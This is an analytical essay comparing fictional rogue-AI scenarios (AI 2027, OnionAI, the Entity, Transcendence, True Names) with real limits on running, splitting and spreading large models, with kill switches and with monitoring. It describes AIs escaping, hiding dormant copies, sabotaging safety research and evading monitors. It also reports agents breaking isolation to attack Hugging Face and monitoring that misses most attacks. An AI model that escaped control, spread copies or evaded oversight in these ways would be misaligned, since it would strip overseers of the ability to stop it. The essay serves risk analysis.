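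On 14 July 2030, opponents cut the direct internet links between Europe and North America and set fire to 18 data centres in the United States, Britain and Japan. The attacks reduce OnionAI's computing power by 32% and the number of its available copies by at most 13%. Had it still had only its original 1,442 copies, more than 1,250 would have survived. It soon has more computing power than before the attacks. The AI considers complete physical disconnection from the internet its one critical weakness and puts the chance of that below 0.01%.

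Growiec slows the self-improvement in a way few novelists do. OnionAI wants to build a much larger version of itself, but it doesn't understand its own workings well enough to be sure the new version would share its goals, which is the same problem people have with OnionAI. So for several years it makes only small improvements and sabotages rival AIs, until it finds a way to grow without changing its goals. It kills 85% of humanity on 16 May 2034, and in August 2036 it orders the rest killed. About four years pass between its release and the first killings, but people would have had to stop it while it was still on the company's servers.

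The most widely read story of an AI that hides at first is probably in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A fictional company, Galvanic, leaves its new AI, Sable, working on hard mathematical problems on a very large number of processors. Sable does much of its thinking in a form that people can't read, and develops its own plans during the run. It later gets copies of itself out of the company and causes a plague that makes people dependent on its help. Galvanic could have stopped Sable during the first run, when it was only on the company's own machines, but saw no reason to. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story is not a prediction of how events will go, which they consider hard to foresee, though they think the ending is easy to predict.

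### The vote in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, people see the danger in time and vote on what to do about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Its stated aim is predictive accuracy. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and its writers worked one period at a time without deciding in advance how it should end.

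The AI runs in the data centres of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each generation of AI to speed up work on the next. AI Futures Project measures this effect with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5, which OpenBrain reaches in early 2026, means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. By January 2027 the multiplier is 3. As an illustration, the scenario also describes a multiplier of 100, which would compress five to ten years of research into 18 to 37 days, after which the improvements would run out. At that rate, the AI would do more than eight years' worth of ordinary research in the month a committee might spend studying a warning.

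In the same month, OpenBrain's safety team finds that its latest AI, Agent-2, could probably survive if it escaped, by hacking into servers, copying itself and evading detection. The tests don't indicate whether it would want to. Its successors don't need to escape. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says people install them throughout the company and the government because they are so useful.

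During 2027 the AIs take over the research and develop goals their makers did not intend. OpenBrain's staff notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research. The company carries on, and someone resigns and leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company people then votes on whether to slow down. China has stolen a copy of an earlier model and is only a few months behind.

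In the first of the two endings, the committee votes to continue. The AIs then design their successors to share their own goals, build robots that build more robots, and by 2030 control almost everything. America and China agree to hand power to a new AI that combines the aims of both countries' systems, without knowing that both systems' aims differ from what their owners wanted. The AIs wait until they can survive without human labour, then kill nearly everybody with a biological weapon.

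The committee has noticed the danger and could still act, but it is afraid of losing the race to China, whose AI might be just as dangerous. Speed and secrecy therefore don't fully explain its failure. In the shutdown rule, *C* now includes the harm of losing that race, and each country's haste raises *C* for the other.

In the second ending, the vote goes the other way. The company uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer way of building AI, and this works, although its people can't be certain that it has. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried for some time to write an ending with a longer slowdown, which would have been safe even if the technical problem took more than a few months to solve, but they couldn't make the international politics believable.

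### Stories as arguments

Critics have called *AI 2027* "just sci-fi". In the interview *daniel kokotaljo*, Jasmine Sun asked its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, how the scenario differed from science fiction. He answered that people write most fiction to entertain or to prove a point, while he was trying to guess what would happen. He granted that the scenario also entertains and alarms people.

His answer explains why he wrote it but doesn't make it accurate, since an honest guess can be as wrong as an invention. A better defence is that readers can check it. AI Futures Project gives dates and quantities, and points out that these will let people judge years later who was right. It also cites a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, which correctly predicted controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and AI models that reason step by step. That is a good record, but AI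 Futures Project chose the examples, and it says the scenario got many things wrong. A fair score would count all the scenario's predictions, including the easy ones. Most novels offer much less to check, though *Terminator 2* gave a date for the end of the world and was wrong.

A more serious criticism is that detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. If a scenario contains 20 independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 0.8^20, or about 1%. People are bad at allowing for this. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a break would follow. The second group gave higher estimates, although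 an invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break alone.

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Lawfare that the scenario is one of many possible futures and that the real one will probably be quite different. Lifland, his co-author, put the chance that their AIs would have the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. He also told AXRP that picking the most likely event at every step produces a bad forecast. If there is a 3% chance each month of an extraordinary event, a writer who always chooses the likelier outcome will never include one, yet there is a 52% chance of at least one over two years. A realistic scenario therefore needs a few unlikely events, and critics can object to each of them.

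Lifland is right about this, but it makes the scenario harder to use as evidence. If the story needs some surprises and could have had many different ones, readers learn almost nothing from the particular ones it includes. Only the general claims are worth believing or disputing, such as that AI research will speed up sharply once AIs do most of it, or that governments will be reluctant to stop while a rival is close behind. The evidence for those claims has to come from outside the story, because its events are made up.

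Branwen's story drew a different complaint, about its many links to real research. In comments below the opening of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* on the forum LessWrong, one reader said the links had overwhelmed him with mild terror, and he was impressed that every one led to a clear example of the danger. Another, Jiro, called them a Gish gallop, a flood of weak arguments that an opponent has no time to answer. A third, LGS, objected to one citation. Branwen mentions an AI that learns to search through possible moves inside its own network, and cites MuZero, a game-playing program, but LGS said MuZero's programmers had built the search in.

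The user nostalgebraist disagreed with LGS about MuZero, because its network learns to predict the results of the search and might come to do some searching itself. But he still couldn't work out how HQU was supposed to be built, even though he had already read many of the cited papers and had reread the first few parts of the story several times. This is more damaging than one doubtful citation. Even if each link supports its sentence, none can show that all the parts would work together in one machine, as the story requires.

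Another LessWrong reader defended the links by arguing that a Gish gallop consists of separate arguments, while Branwen makes one argument and supports each step. Rob Bensinger also thought the charge was unfair, and he wrote out what a good version of it would look like. The critic would check three of the links, report what was wrong with each, and conclude that if the details didn't hold up, the realism was a dishonest trick and plain technobabble would have been better. This is a reasonable standard for all fiction of this kind, and Jiro's comment doesn't meet it.

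Authors also can't control what lesson readers take away. *AI 2027* states that it is not a recommendation, but some critics complained that many readers took it as one, and as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. This is easy to understand, since in the plot China's theft makes the race closer and fear of China decides the vote. Growiec reduces this problem by telling readers exactly what he wants them to do, but that gives them more reason to suspect that he arranged the plot to support it.

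Lifland told AXRP that he favors scenarios partly because they feel more pressing than abstract arguments and more people read them to the end. These are good reasons to write a scenario, but they don't make it more likely to be true, since a false one would benefit in the same way. His stronger reasons are that a concrete story lets people who disagree point to the step they reject, and helps people who agree decide which work is most urgent.

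The writer of a scenario story also chooses *T*, *N* and *R*. Branwen could have given the laboratory's managers the authority to press the button, and Growiec could have had his executives take a month to decide instead of two days. Their stories show that people could lose the race, but not how often they would. *AI 2027* does slightly better by telling the story twice with one vote changed, which shows how much its authors think depends on that vote. They couldn't write a believable long slowdown, which may mean that one is very hard to achieve, or only that they didn't think of a way. They planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, so someone else could attempt a long slowdown.

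## How the stories let the AI be stopped

Branwen and Growiec could let the AI win because they wanted to warn their readers. Film-makers usually want somebody to stop the AI by the end, even after two hours of showing that nobody can. The AI then needs a weakness, and the ending works only as well as that weakness fits what the audience already knows. Brown's machine could fairly have lost to the switch that disconnects its parts. But a writer abandons the premise if an AI that has spread everywhere turns out to run in only one place.

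### A core at the bottom of the sea

The Entity, the AI in Christopher McQuarrie's films *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), starts out as a cyberweapon. Its makers test it on the *Sevastopol*, a new Russian stealth submarine, but it goes rogue, tricks the crew into sinking themselves with their own torpedo, and disappears into cyberspace. By the time the hero, Ethan Hunt, hears of it, it can control defence, intelligence and financial networks around the world. It breaks into his team's communications and imitates a colleague's voice to send him into an ambush.

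The Entity still has a core, its source code, which is in a chamber in the sunken submarine. Everyone in the first film is chasing the two-part key to that chamber, but only Denlinger, the US Director of National Intelligence, knows what the key opens. The source code would let people destroy the Entity or control it. Most governments want to control it, and Hunt wants to destroy it.

Source code is the text that programmers write, which other software turns into a running program. Hunt's side could search the Entity's source code for flaws, so it is worth having. But it isn't a core, and wrecking the chamber would not affect the copies of the Entity that are already running. The code in the submarine is also an old version. If the Entity has rewritten itself since the sinking, the flaws that Hunt's programmers find may no longer exist. Any plot that gives a self-improving AI a hidden original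 has this difficulty, because programmers can learn less from the original as the AI improves.

The second film gives the Entity a better weakness. The Entity is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals and intends to launch them, which would destroy many of the computers it runs on. To survive, it demands access to a digital bunker in South Africa. It therefore avoids the flaw Phil Watts finds in Skynet, which he says commits suicide by starting a nuclear war. But retreating to the bunker puts the Entity in a single location, as P-1 was at Pi-Delta.

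Hunt's team sets a trap there. His friend Luther Stickell has written the Poison Pill, a program designed to attack the Entity, and Hunt dives to the wreck for a module called the Podkova. Connecting the two should make the Entity enter a portable drive instead of the bunker's mainframe. Hunt connects them in mid-air after a fight between two biplanes, and his ally Grace traps the Entity just before the missiles launch.

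This weakness follows from the Entity's own plan, but the trap requires the Entity to make an odd mistake. A program moves by copying itself to the new place and then deleting the original, and the Entity has no reason to delete its copies outside the bunker before the missiles destroy them. Any copy left outside could still launch the missiles. The transfer is also implausibly quick. If the Entity takes up ten terabytes, copying it to the drive over a connection of 100 gigabits a second would take more than 13 minutes.

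Hunt and Grace have not destroyed the Entity either. In the last scene, in Trafalgar Square, she hands him the drive that holds it. Governments spent two films trying to get hold of the AI while it was scattered across the world's networks, and they could now get it by stealing the drive from him.

### Giving up the network

Brunner's characters knew that they could kill the tapeworm by demolishing the network, but they thought the damage would be too great. In Wally Pfister's film *Transcendence* (2014), people accept the loss of the network to stop the AI.

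The AI is, or believes it is, Will Caster, an AI researcher. An anti-technology terrorist shoots Will with a bullet containing polonium, and as he is dying, his wife, Evelyn, uploads his mind to a quantum computer. Their friend Max Waters doubts that the result is Will and wants it shut down. When the terrorists come for the machine, Evelyn connects it to the internet by satellite, and Will escapes before they wreck the equipment. Over the next two years, he builds a laboratory under a desert town and makes great advances in medicine and energy. He also becomes able to control the minds of people he has treated. His microscopic machines spread through the air and water, removing pollution and disease, and he extends himself to every networked computer in the world.

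Max and the terrorists write a computer virus that will delete Will's source code. Because Will is in everything, the virus will also bring down the technology that civilisation runs on. This is consistent with the premise, since an AI that can't be separated from that technology can only be destroyed along with it. It is also more honest than most such endings, because the film-makers don't pretend that the technology will recover quickly.

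The shutdown rule justifies a loss that large only if a disastrous takeover is very likely. People have some evidence that Will is dangerous, because he can control his patients, but he also cures them, which is some evidence against it. The film-makers never settle how likely a takeover is.

The way the virus reaches Will is much less consistent. Evelyn infects herself with it and asks him to upload her mind, but he notices the virus at once. Her allies shell the laboratory, fatally wounding her and destroying much of its power supply. Will explains that he has enough power left either to heal her or to upload the virus. But an AI that occupies the world's computers shouldn't run short of electricity because of an attack on one desert town. Healing Evelyn may require the laboratory's equipment, but any computer could load the virus. The attack makes sense only if the laboratory is Will's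 core, which contradicts what the audience has learned about him.

In the end, one of the attackers threatens to kill Max, Evelyn asks Will to save him, and Will chooses to upload the virus, knowing what it will do. An AI that wanted to rule the world would have let Max die, so the plan could succeed only against an AI willing to sacrifice itself for a friend, which is the kind people had the least reason to destroy.

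Three years after the blackout, Max finds a drop of water in the Casters' garden that instantly cleans a puddle of oil. Some of Will's tiny machines have survived there inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that keeps out radio signals. The virus spread through connections, so it missed the machines in the cage, just as a clean-up of infected computers misses the copy in an old backup.

### Matching the AI's computing power

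The heroes of Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) become as powerful as the AI, so they don't need it to have a core. They are hackers who call themselves warlocks and experience the world's computer network as a magical landscape. The US government discovers the identity of one of them, Roger Pollack, and forces him to investigate a newcomer called the Mailman. The Mailman promises his recruits power in the real world and claims to have caused a revolution in Venezuela. He communicates only in writing and takes a long time to answer, so Pollack and another warlock, Erythrina, begin to suspect he is an alien whose messages have to cross space.

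With the government's permission, the two warlocks use the old ARPANET to take over computing power around the world. They fight the Mailman with programs while both sides turn military weapons on each other's bodies and machines. The warlocks win, but the damage to computer systems causes a worldwide depression. SciFi Mind's review of the novella notes that they have come close to being gods, able to manipulate almost any institution, and that they give up this power.

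Erythrina later works out what they were fighting. About ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency had tried to automate the protection of computer systems. They wrote a small program, or kernel, that would live inside large systems and slowly grow in power and awareness, whatever the operators did. Managers cancelled the project, but somebody probably left a copy running. The Mailman was on Earth all along. His delays occurred because he needed hours of processing for a few seconds of conscious thought, not because he was far away. Ordinary programs handled everything that required a quick reaction.

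Vinge's figures are consistent. Erythrina estimates that the Mailman had been running for several years but had been self-aware for a total of only 15 or 20 hours. If "several" means three, he ran for about 26,000 hours, so each second of awareness took 22 to 29 minutes of processing. Two hours of processing would produce four or five seconds of thought, enough for a short message.

Of the four endings, this one is the most consistent with what came before. The Mailman's weakness is visible from the start as a delay, which Pollack and Erythrina notice but misinterpret. The story also reverses the usual assumption that an AI thinks faster than people. The Mailman can control a great deal, but he can't rethink his strategy during a battle that lasts minutes.

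The method has a serious drawback, which Vinge takes up in the second half of the story. To defeat the Mailman, two people must acquire the power that made him dangerous, and nobody can force them to give it up. Afterwards the government allows only one of them on the network at a time, so that it can use the other as a weapon if necessary. This precaution has already failed, because in the few minutes when she was supposed to be giving up her power, Erythrina worked out how to make the kernel accept a human personality. She is an old woman who has had a stroke, and each time she goes on the network she moves a little more of herself into it.

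Erythrina admits this to Pollack, who has come to her flat suspecting that she is the new Mailman, and tells him that he could probably still stop her. He decides not to because he trusts her. Colonel Hume would not have accepted trust as a reason to leave Webmind running. Pollack has known Erythrina for years, and Hume had no such history with Webmind, but even Pollack doesn't know what she will be like after a century in the network.

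The Mailman may not be entirely gone. Erythrina is sure that copies of the kernel remain, "like little cancers in the System", but thinks that she and Pollack can deal with them one at a time. This is reasonable if a kernel takes years to become dangerous, as the first one did, because even hunters who need six months to find each copy would have plenty of time. But Pollack also thinks that processors will keep getting faster, until everyone owns as much computing power as now takes a planet's resources. A kernel might then become dangerous within weeks on a home computer.

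### A trailer in Virginia

"Kill Switch", an episode of the television series *The X-Files*, was broadcast in February 1998. William Gibson, who had written *Neuromancer*, wrote it with his friend Tom Maddox. A famous programmer, Donald Gelman, has created an AI and is trying to finish a virus that would destroy it. The AI phones several drug dealers and two US marshals with tips that bring them to the diner where Gelman is working, and he dies in the shoot-out. It also controls a military satellite with a beam weapon, which it fires at anyone it considers an enemy once it finds them.

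Gelman's colleague Esther Nairn tells the FBI agents Mulder and Scully that they can destroy the AI only by finding the computer that stores it. Mulder looks for the computer's internet connection and learns of a secret T3 line, a fast and expensive kind of data link, in Fairfax County, Virginia. He follows the line to a trailer full of computer equipment.

The trailer is a core, but the writers give a sensible reason why Mulder can find it. An AI that thinks in one place and acts all over the country has to send and receive a lot of data, which takes a cable that somebody can trace. The writers are less convincing about why the AI has stayed there. A T3 line carries about 45 megabits a second. If the AI occupied ten gigabytes, roughly a large hard disk in 1998, it could have sent a complete copy of itself elsewhere in half an hour, and Esther has no way of knowing whether it did.

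The AI captures Mulder and torments him with visions to make him reveal where the virus is. Scully puts the disc into the machine, the AI lets Mulder go, and Esther stays behind to upload her own mind. The satellite then destroys the trailer. Later, the agents' friends receive the message "Bite me", which Esther had earlier said to Scully. In the last scene, security cameras at a similar trailer in Nebraska follow a boy fetching his football.

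The AI may have been running in two trailers all along, in which case the one Mulder found was never its only location. Or it may have had a core in the first trailer that it could leave, and moved after he found it. Either way, destroying that trailer didn't show that the AI was gone, and Mulder and Scully haven't seen the other one, in Nebraska.

Without that last scene, they would have to judge from what happened next. Suppose they think it equally likely that the AI died and that it survived. If a surviving AI had an 80% chance of staying hidden for a year, a quiet year would lower the probability that it survived only from 50% to 44%. If the AI were reckless and had only a 10% chance of staying hidden, the same quiet year would lower the probability to 9%. This AI had a secret data line that could have helped it hide, so a quiet year would be weaker evidence that it had died.

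### The endings compared

The table sorts twelve novels, stories, films and television episodes by what has happened to the AI at the end.

| Ending | Works |
|---|---|
| Destroyed or captured, at least apparently | *The Adolescence of P-1*; *True Names*; *Computer One*; "Kill Switch"; *The Final Reckoning* |
| Stopped at the cost of the network | *Transcendence* |
| Reconciled with people | *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*; the WWW trilogy |
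| Left in control | "Answer"; "Dial F for Frankenstein"; *Colossus*; *Terminator 3* |

The twelve works in the table were chosen because each helps explain a device or a way of defeating an AI. A different twelve could easily have reversed the proportions, so the table can show that an ending exists but not how common it is.

In Hogan's novel, the reconciliation comes when Spartacus realises that the crew are thinking beings like itself and stops fighting, whereas Webmind never wanted a fight and has to win over the people who do. Both endings avoid the difficulty of finding a weakness in the AI, but they require it to have goals that people can live with.

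In five of the six works in the first row, where people apparently stop the AI, something of it remains. P-1 answers from a terminal months after its apparent death, kernels of the Mailman are still hidden in the network, the Entity is intact on its drive, and the other two endings leave the Nebraska trailer and Will's surviving machines. A surviving fragment makes a good last scene and leaves room for a sequel, and the writer doesn't have to explain how anyone could know that the last copy was gone.

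### Good-story bias

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), gave a reason to distrust what such stories suggest about the future. Much of what people hear about the future comes from fiction. If that shapes their sense of what is realistic, they will overestimate the chance of events that make good stories, because those events feel familiar. He called this *good-story bias*. As an example, he asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without another civilisation replacing it. That may be much more likely than heroes driving off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be very entertaining to watch.

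Bostrom recommends treating dramatic possibilities as less likely and dull ones as more likely. He thought this might also raise the estimated total risk of extinction. Whether it does depends on the size of each correction, which his argument does not establish. Suppose somebody gives a 6% chance to extinction after a long war with robots and 1% to extinction that nobody sees coming. Correcting for the bias might halve the first figure to 3%. If it also doubles the second to 2%, the total falls from 7% to 5%. If it raises the second to 5% instead, the total rises to 8%.

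The argument also depends on films and novels shaping people's estimates, which Bostrom supposes without offering evidence. He describes the psychology of risk perception as messy and its findings on bias as ambiguous.

People stop the AI in only six of the twelve works in the table, and they lose outright in four. This gives little support to a simple version of his idea, that fiction promises victory because a plot needs an opponent the heroes can beat.

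The length of the works matters, however. "Answer" and "Dial F for Frankenstein" are short stories that end on a shock, with no room for a campaign against the machine. In the ten longer works, the AI is left in control only twice, and in both cases the series continues. Jones wrote a sequel whose title, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), reveals that the AI is defeated. The first *Terminator* film had already established that Skynet sends a killer back in time because the human resistance will defeat it. Audiences therefore watch the third film knowing that Skynet will lose the war, even though it has no core. Writers of long stories seem reluctant to leave people with no chance, although ten works chosen for other reasons can't establish that.

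Bostrom's claim was more about struggle and warning than victory, and the table fits that claim better. None of the twelve works has humanity vanish before anyone knows that something is wrong. Even Dwar Ev has time to leap for the switch. The people in *Colossus* lose only after a long contest in which they make plans and nearly carry one out.

The scenario stories come closer to the ending that Bostrom thought nobody would film. Most of the people OnionAI kills don't know they are in danger. Growiec can still make a story out of this because he follows the AI, which gives readers years of warning that the victims don't get. An extinction that left no AI behind would be harder to write, but Growiec's AI survives, as Branwen's does, so the story still has a character to follow.

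Good-story bias can also make people too afraid. A machine that rebels makes a good story, so by Bostrom's reasoning people should suspect that they overestimate the chance of an open robot uprising. He was concerned with how people overlook dull ways humanity might end, but they also overlook dull successes, such as when the makers of the runaway worm at Xerox stopped it with a command.

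## The fiction compared with real networks and AI systems

The runaway worm at Xerox could move into any idle Alto because it fitted in the machine's memory, which was usually 128 kilobytes. A leading AI model of 2026 is several million times as large, which limits where it can run.

### What one copy needs

Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, is a convenient example because its size is public. Mistral (2026) gives it 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights. If each takes one byte, a copy of the model occupies

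1.05 trillion × 1 byte = 1,050 gigabytes.

To run at a useful speed, the model needs all 1,050 gigabytes in fast memory. A common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes, and 1,050 / 80 ≈ 13.1, so one copy needs at least 14 of these chips, plus some memory for the text it is working on. A large data centre has thousands of these chips. A phone with 12 gigabytes of memory could hold about 1% of the model.

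Compression shrinks the model, but not enough for ordinary computers to run it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral also offers a compressed version that runs on four of Nvidia's newer and larger chips. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, puts that version at about 610 gigabytes, while Apple's best laptop has 128 gigabytes of memory and its best desktop has 512. Other people have compressed the model to between 233 and 378 gigabytes, which would fit in the desktop's memory, but nobody has published a measurement of how much ability the model loses.

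The model uses only 52 billion of its parameters for each word fragment it produces, but the selection changes from one fragment to the next, so the computer needs access to all the parameters. A laptop could store them on its disk and read the ones needed for each fragment. Reading 52 gigabytes at 7 gigabytes a second takes more than seven seconds, so a page of 500 words would take about 80 minutes. Keeping the most frequently used parameters in memory would speed this up, but the AI would still be closer in speed to Vinge's slow Mailman than to Skynet.

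Skynet therefore could not run well on the office and dormitory computers it uses in *Terminator 3*, but it could run in a few thousand data centres and still have no core. Commercial AI already works roughly like this. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that Claude and ChatGPT run in multiple data centres, so destroying one would not shut down either system. However, the systems' owners know where all of these data centres are.

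Storing a copy of Mistral Large 4 is much easier than running one. The compressed file would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive, which needs no electricity in storage. Growiec's OnionAI, with its dormant copies in 112 countries, is more realistic on this point than Skynet. Mistral has let anyone download the weights, and nobody, including Mistral, could now find every copy. If shutdown includes preventing a restart, nobody can shut the model down. It is not a rogue AI, though, and each copy does nothing until somebody finds the chips to run it and starts it.

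### Thinking over long distances

Several computers that are each too small could hold the model between them, as P-1's mainframes did. Each would do its part of the calculation and send the result to the next. The last one produces a word fragment, and the first needs that fragment before it can begin the next one. With 14 computers in the ring, every fragment costs 14 trips across the network. If a trip over the internet takes 50 milliseconds, the delay is

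14 × 0.05 seconds = 0.7 seconds

per fragment, on top of the time for the calculation. An answer of 1,000 words, or about 1,300 fragments, would take 15 minutes. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and 100,000 fragments of reasoning would take more than 19 hours. Inside a data centre, a trip takes a small fraction of a millisecond and the delay almost disappears.

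The 50 milliseconds is an assumption, but experiments have produced similar speeds. Petals, a system that pools volunteers' computers, ran a model with 176 billion parameters at roughly one step a second, according to *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026). That model is a sixth of the size of Mistral's. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of distance by dividing a model with 30 billion parameters among three computers, first in one data centre and then in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. The time spent sending data between computers rose from 10 to 58 milliseconds, and from 18% to 57% of the total. Those states are close together, so a worldwide AI would probably face longer delays.

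Better software can recover some of the lost time. Chen and colleagues built a system that reduced average delays by up to 43% compared with earlier systems. Even if the whole 0.7 seconds shrank by that much, 0.4 seconds per fragment would remain.

The model was set up to get through as much work as possible rather than to answer quickly. A split AI is much better at handling a lot of work, because a computer waiting for one piece of text to come round the ring can work on others, so 14 computers could keep at least 14 trains of thought going. Such an AI could pursue many slow projects at once, but it would be at a disadvantage in a battle that lasted minutes.

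Home computers also go offline at times. If each of the 14 is available 95% of the time, all of them are available together only 0.95^14 ≈ 49% of the time. With two computers for each part, the chance that every part is available rises to about 97%. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallax*, built a system that assembles a working chain from parts of different copies in this way, and ran models with up to tens of billions of parameters on volunteers' machines. They found that each extra computer in a chain adds more delay than it saves. Their software therefore uses as few computers per copy as it can, keeps them in one region, and makes more copies.

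An AI that followed the same reasoning would become a replicated AI, with complete copies on small groups of powerful machines. That would protect it against losing any one group. But powerful machines are expensive, use a lot of electricity, and are far less common than office computers, so people would have fewer places to search.

### How fast a large model can spread

An AI model's size also slows its spread. Chen and colleagues say that home internet connections often carry between 20 and 500 megabits a second. At those speeds, sending a model as large as Mistral's, which is 1,050 gigabytes, takes between five days and five hours. Hertling's Phage doubles about every 23 minutes, and a model that large could match it only if each copy had a connection of about six gigabits a second. Data centres have connections that fast. At 100 gigabits a second, the transfer takes 84 seconds, so a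 large AI could in principle spread quickly between data centres, but not through people's homes.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has found that models can do many of the separate tasks needed to copy themselves. But it cautions that success in simplified tests doesn't show they could complete the whole process in the real world.

An AI can also do damage far away without moving there. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, counted about 1,200 agents that were communicating although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to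 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

This is the closest real event to the fiction. Many agents cooperated to attack a target that nobody had given them, and the company running them didn't realise it until nine days after the attack began. But the agents don't seem to have wanted power or survival. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them. Most fictional AIs also act with a single will, whereas about 500 of these agents took no part.

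The nine days before OpenAI's discovery correspond to *N* in the race between an AI and the people trying to stop it. OpenAI could still act against the agents after that delay because it was running them itself. If the agents had been able to carry on without OpenAI after a week, the discovery would have come two days too late.

### Kill switches

OpenAI has since changed its procedures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published in September 2026, reports that one AI now monitors the reasoning that other AIs write out, and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The managers in Branwen's story follow the opposite rule and leave everything running until they have confirmed that the alarm is real. Under OpenAI's rule, staff who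 are still undecided after 30 minutes must pause the activity, and false alarms cause little disruption as long as staff can recognise most of them within that time.

OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI is judging its own system against an attack it has already studied, and the next attack may look different.

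Anthropic's figures show how hard detection can be. According to Axios, the company tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. It missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. The other 12 must have been caught in some rounds and missed in others, so a single round caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks on average. If the rounds had been independent, with even a 50% chance of catching each attack, ten rounds would have missed only about one attack in 1,000. Repetition helped much less because the monitoring kept missing the same attacks, so here the shared weakness is in the defenses.

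People designed the simulated attacks to be difficult, so the real detection rate could be higher, but it could be lower against an AI that looks for gaps. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

Salesforce, a business software company, already sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. An operator can use it to stop one request, one agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs to act. Salesforce claims that the stop order holds even if the agent resists. The product should work well against an agent that has to use the company's systems, but it gives the operator no control over a copy of the model running on somebody else's chips.

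Axios also describes the basic problem: "There's no single plug to pull." A strong AI runs on many computers, which a company has to turn off separately. A company that owns the computers mostly needs to prepare for this. Shutting the AI down is much harder for a government that owns few of the computers and doesn't know which ones the AI is using.

### RAND's exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, put people in this position in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior officials advising the President. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and 11 of those took part in the same run. Most of the others were analysts.

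A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

During the first half, the participants struggled most with deciding whether to treat China or a rogue AI as the attacker. If it was China, they thought the United States should prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. They could hardly do both, but they identified some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of vital services.

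In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to turn them off selectively. Private companies had built and installed the machines, often abroad. Some participants suggested building physical off switches into such machines in advance. In two runs, participants also discussed whether to ask the public for help. Some were willing to have civilians destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

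Smith and colleagues report that many participants in the RAND exercise concluded that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so far. The exercise is good evidence that the government lacked a plan. It doesn't show how likely an AI is to spread that far, because RAND's designers chose how far the AI would spread.

Participants who wanted to counterattack suggested measures ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Michael Vermeer, one of the exercise's designers, examined the more extreme options in a separate paper.

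### Three ways to fight an AI that is everywhere

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assumes that containment has already failed. In his scenario, the AI has spread around the world or soon will, it threatens an imminent catastrophe, and it can function without people to maintain it. He considers only methods that the United States could use quickly, on its own and with worldwide effect, and identifies three.

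The most violent is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would therefore take

(150 million km² × 10%) / 100,000 km² = 150 explosions.

Buildings weaken the pulse, and one with metal walls and no windows reduces it tenfold. Large data centres may be among the better protected buildings. The pulse could therefore spare many of the AI's computers while destroying the power grid that people depend on. Other countries might also mistake the explosions for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks this option is probably not viable. He says it would be better to cut power to the data centres the AI is using, if people know which ones they are.

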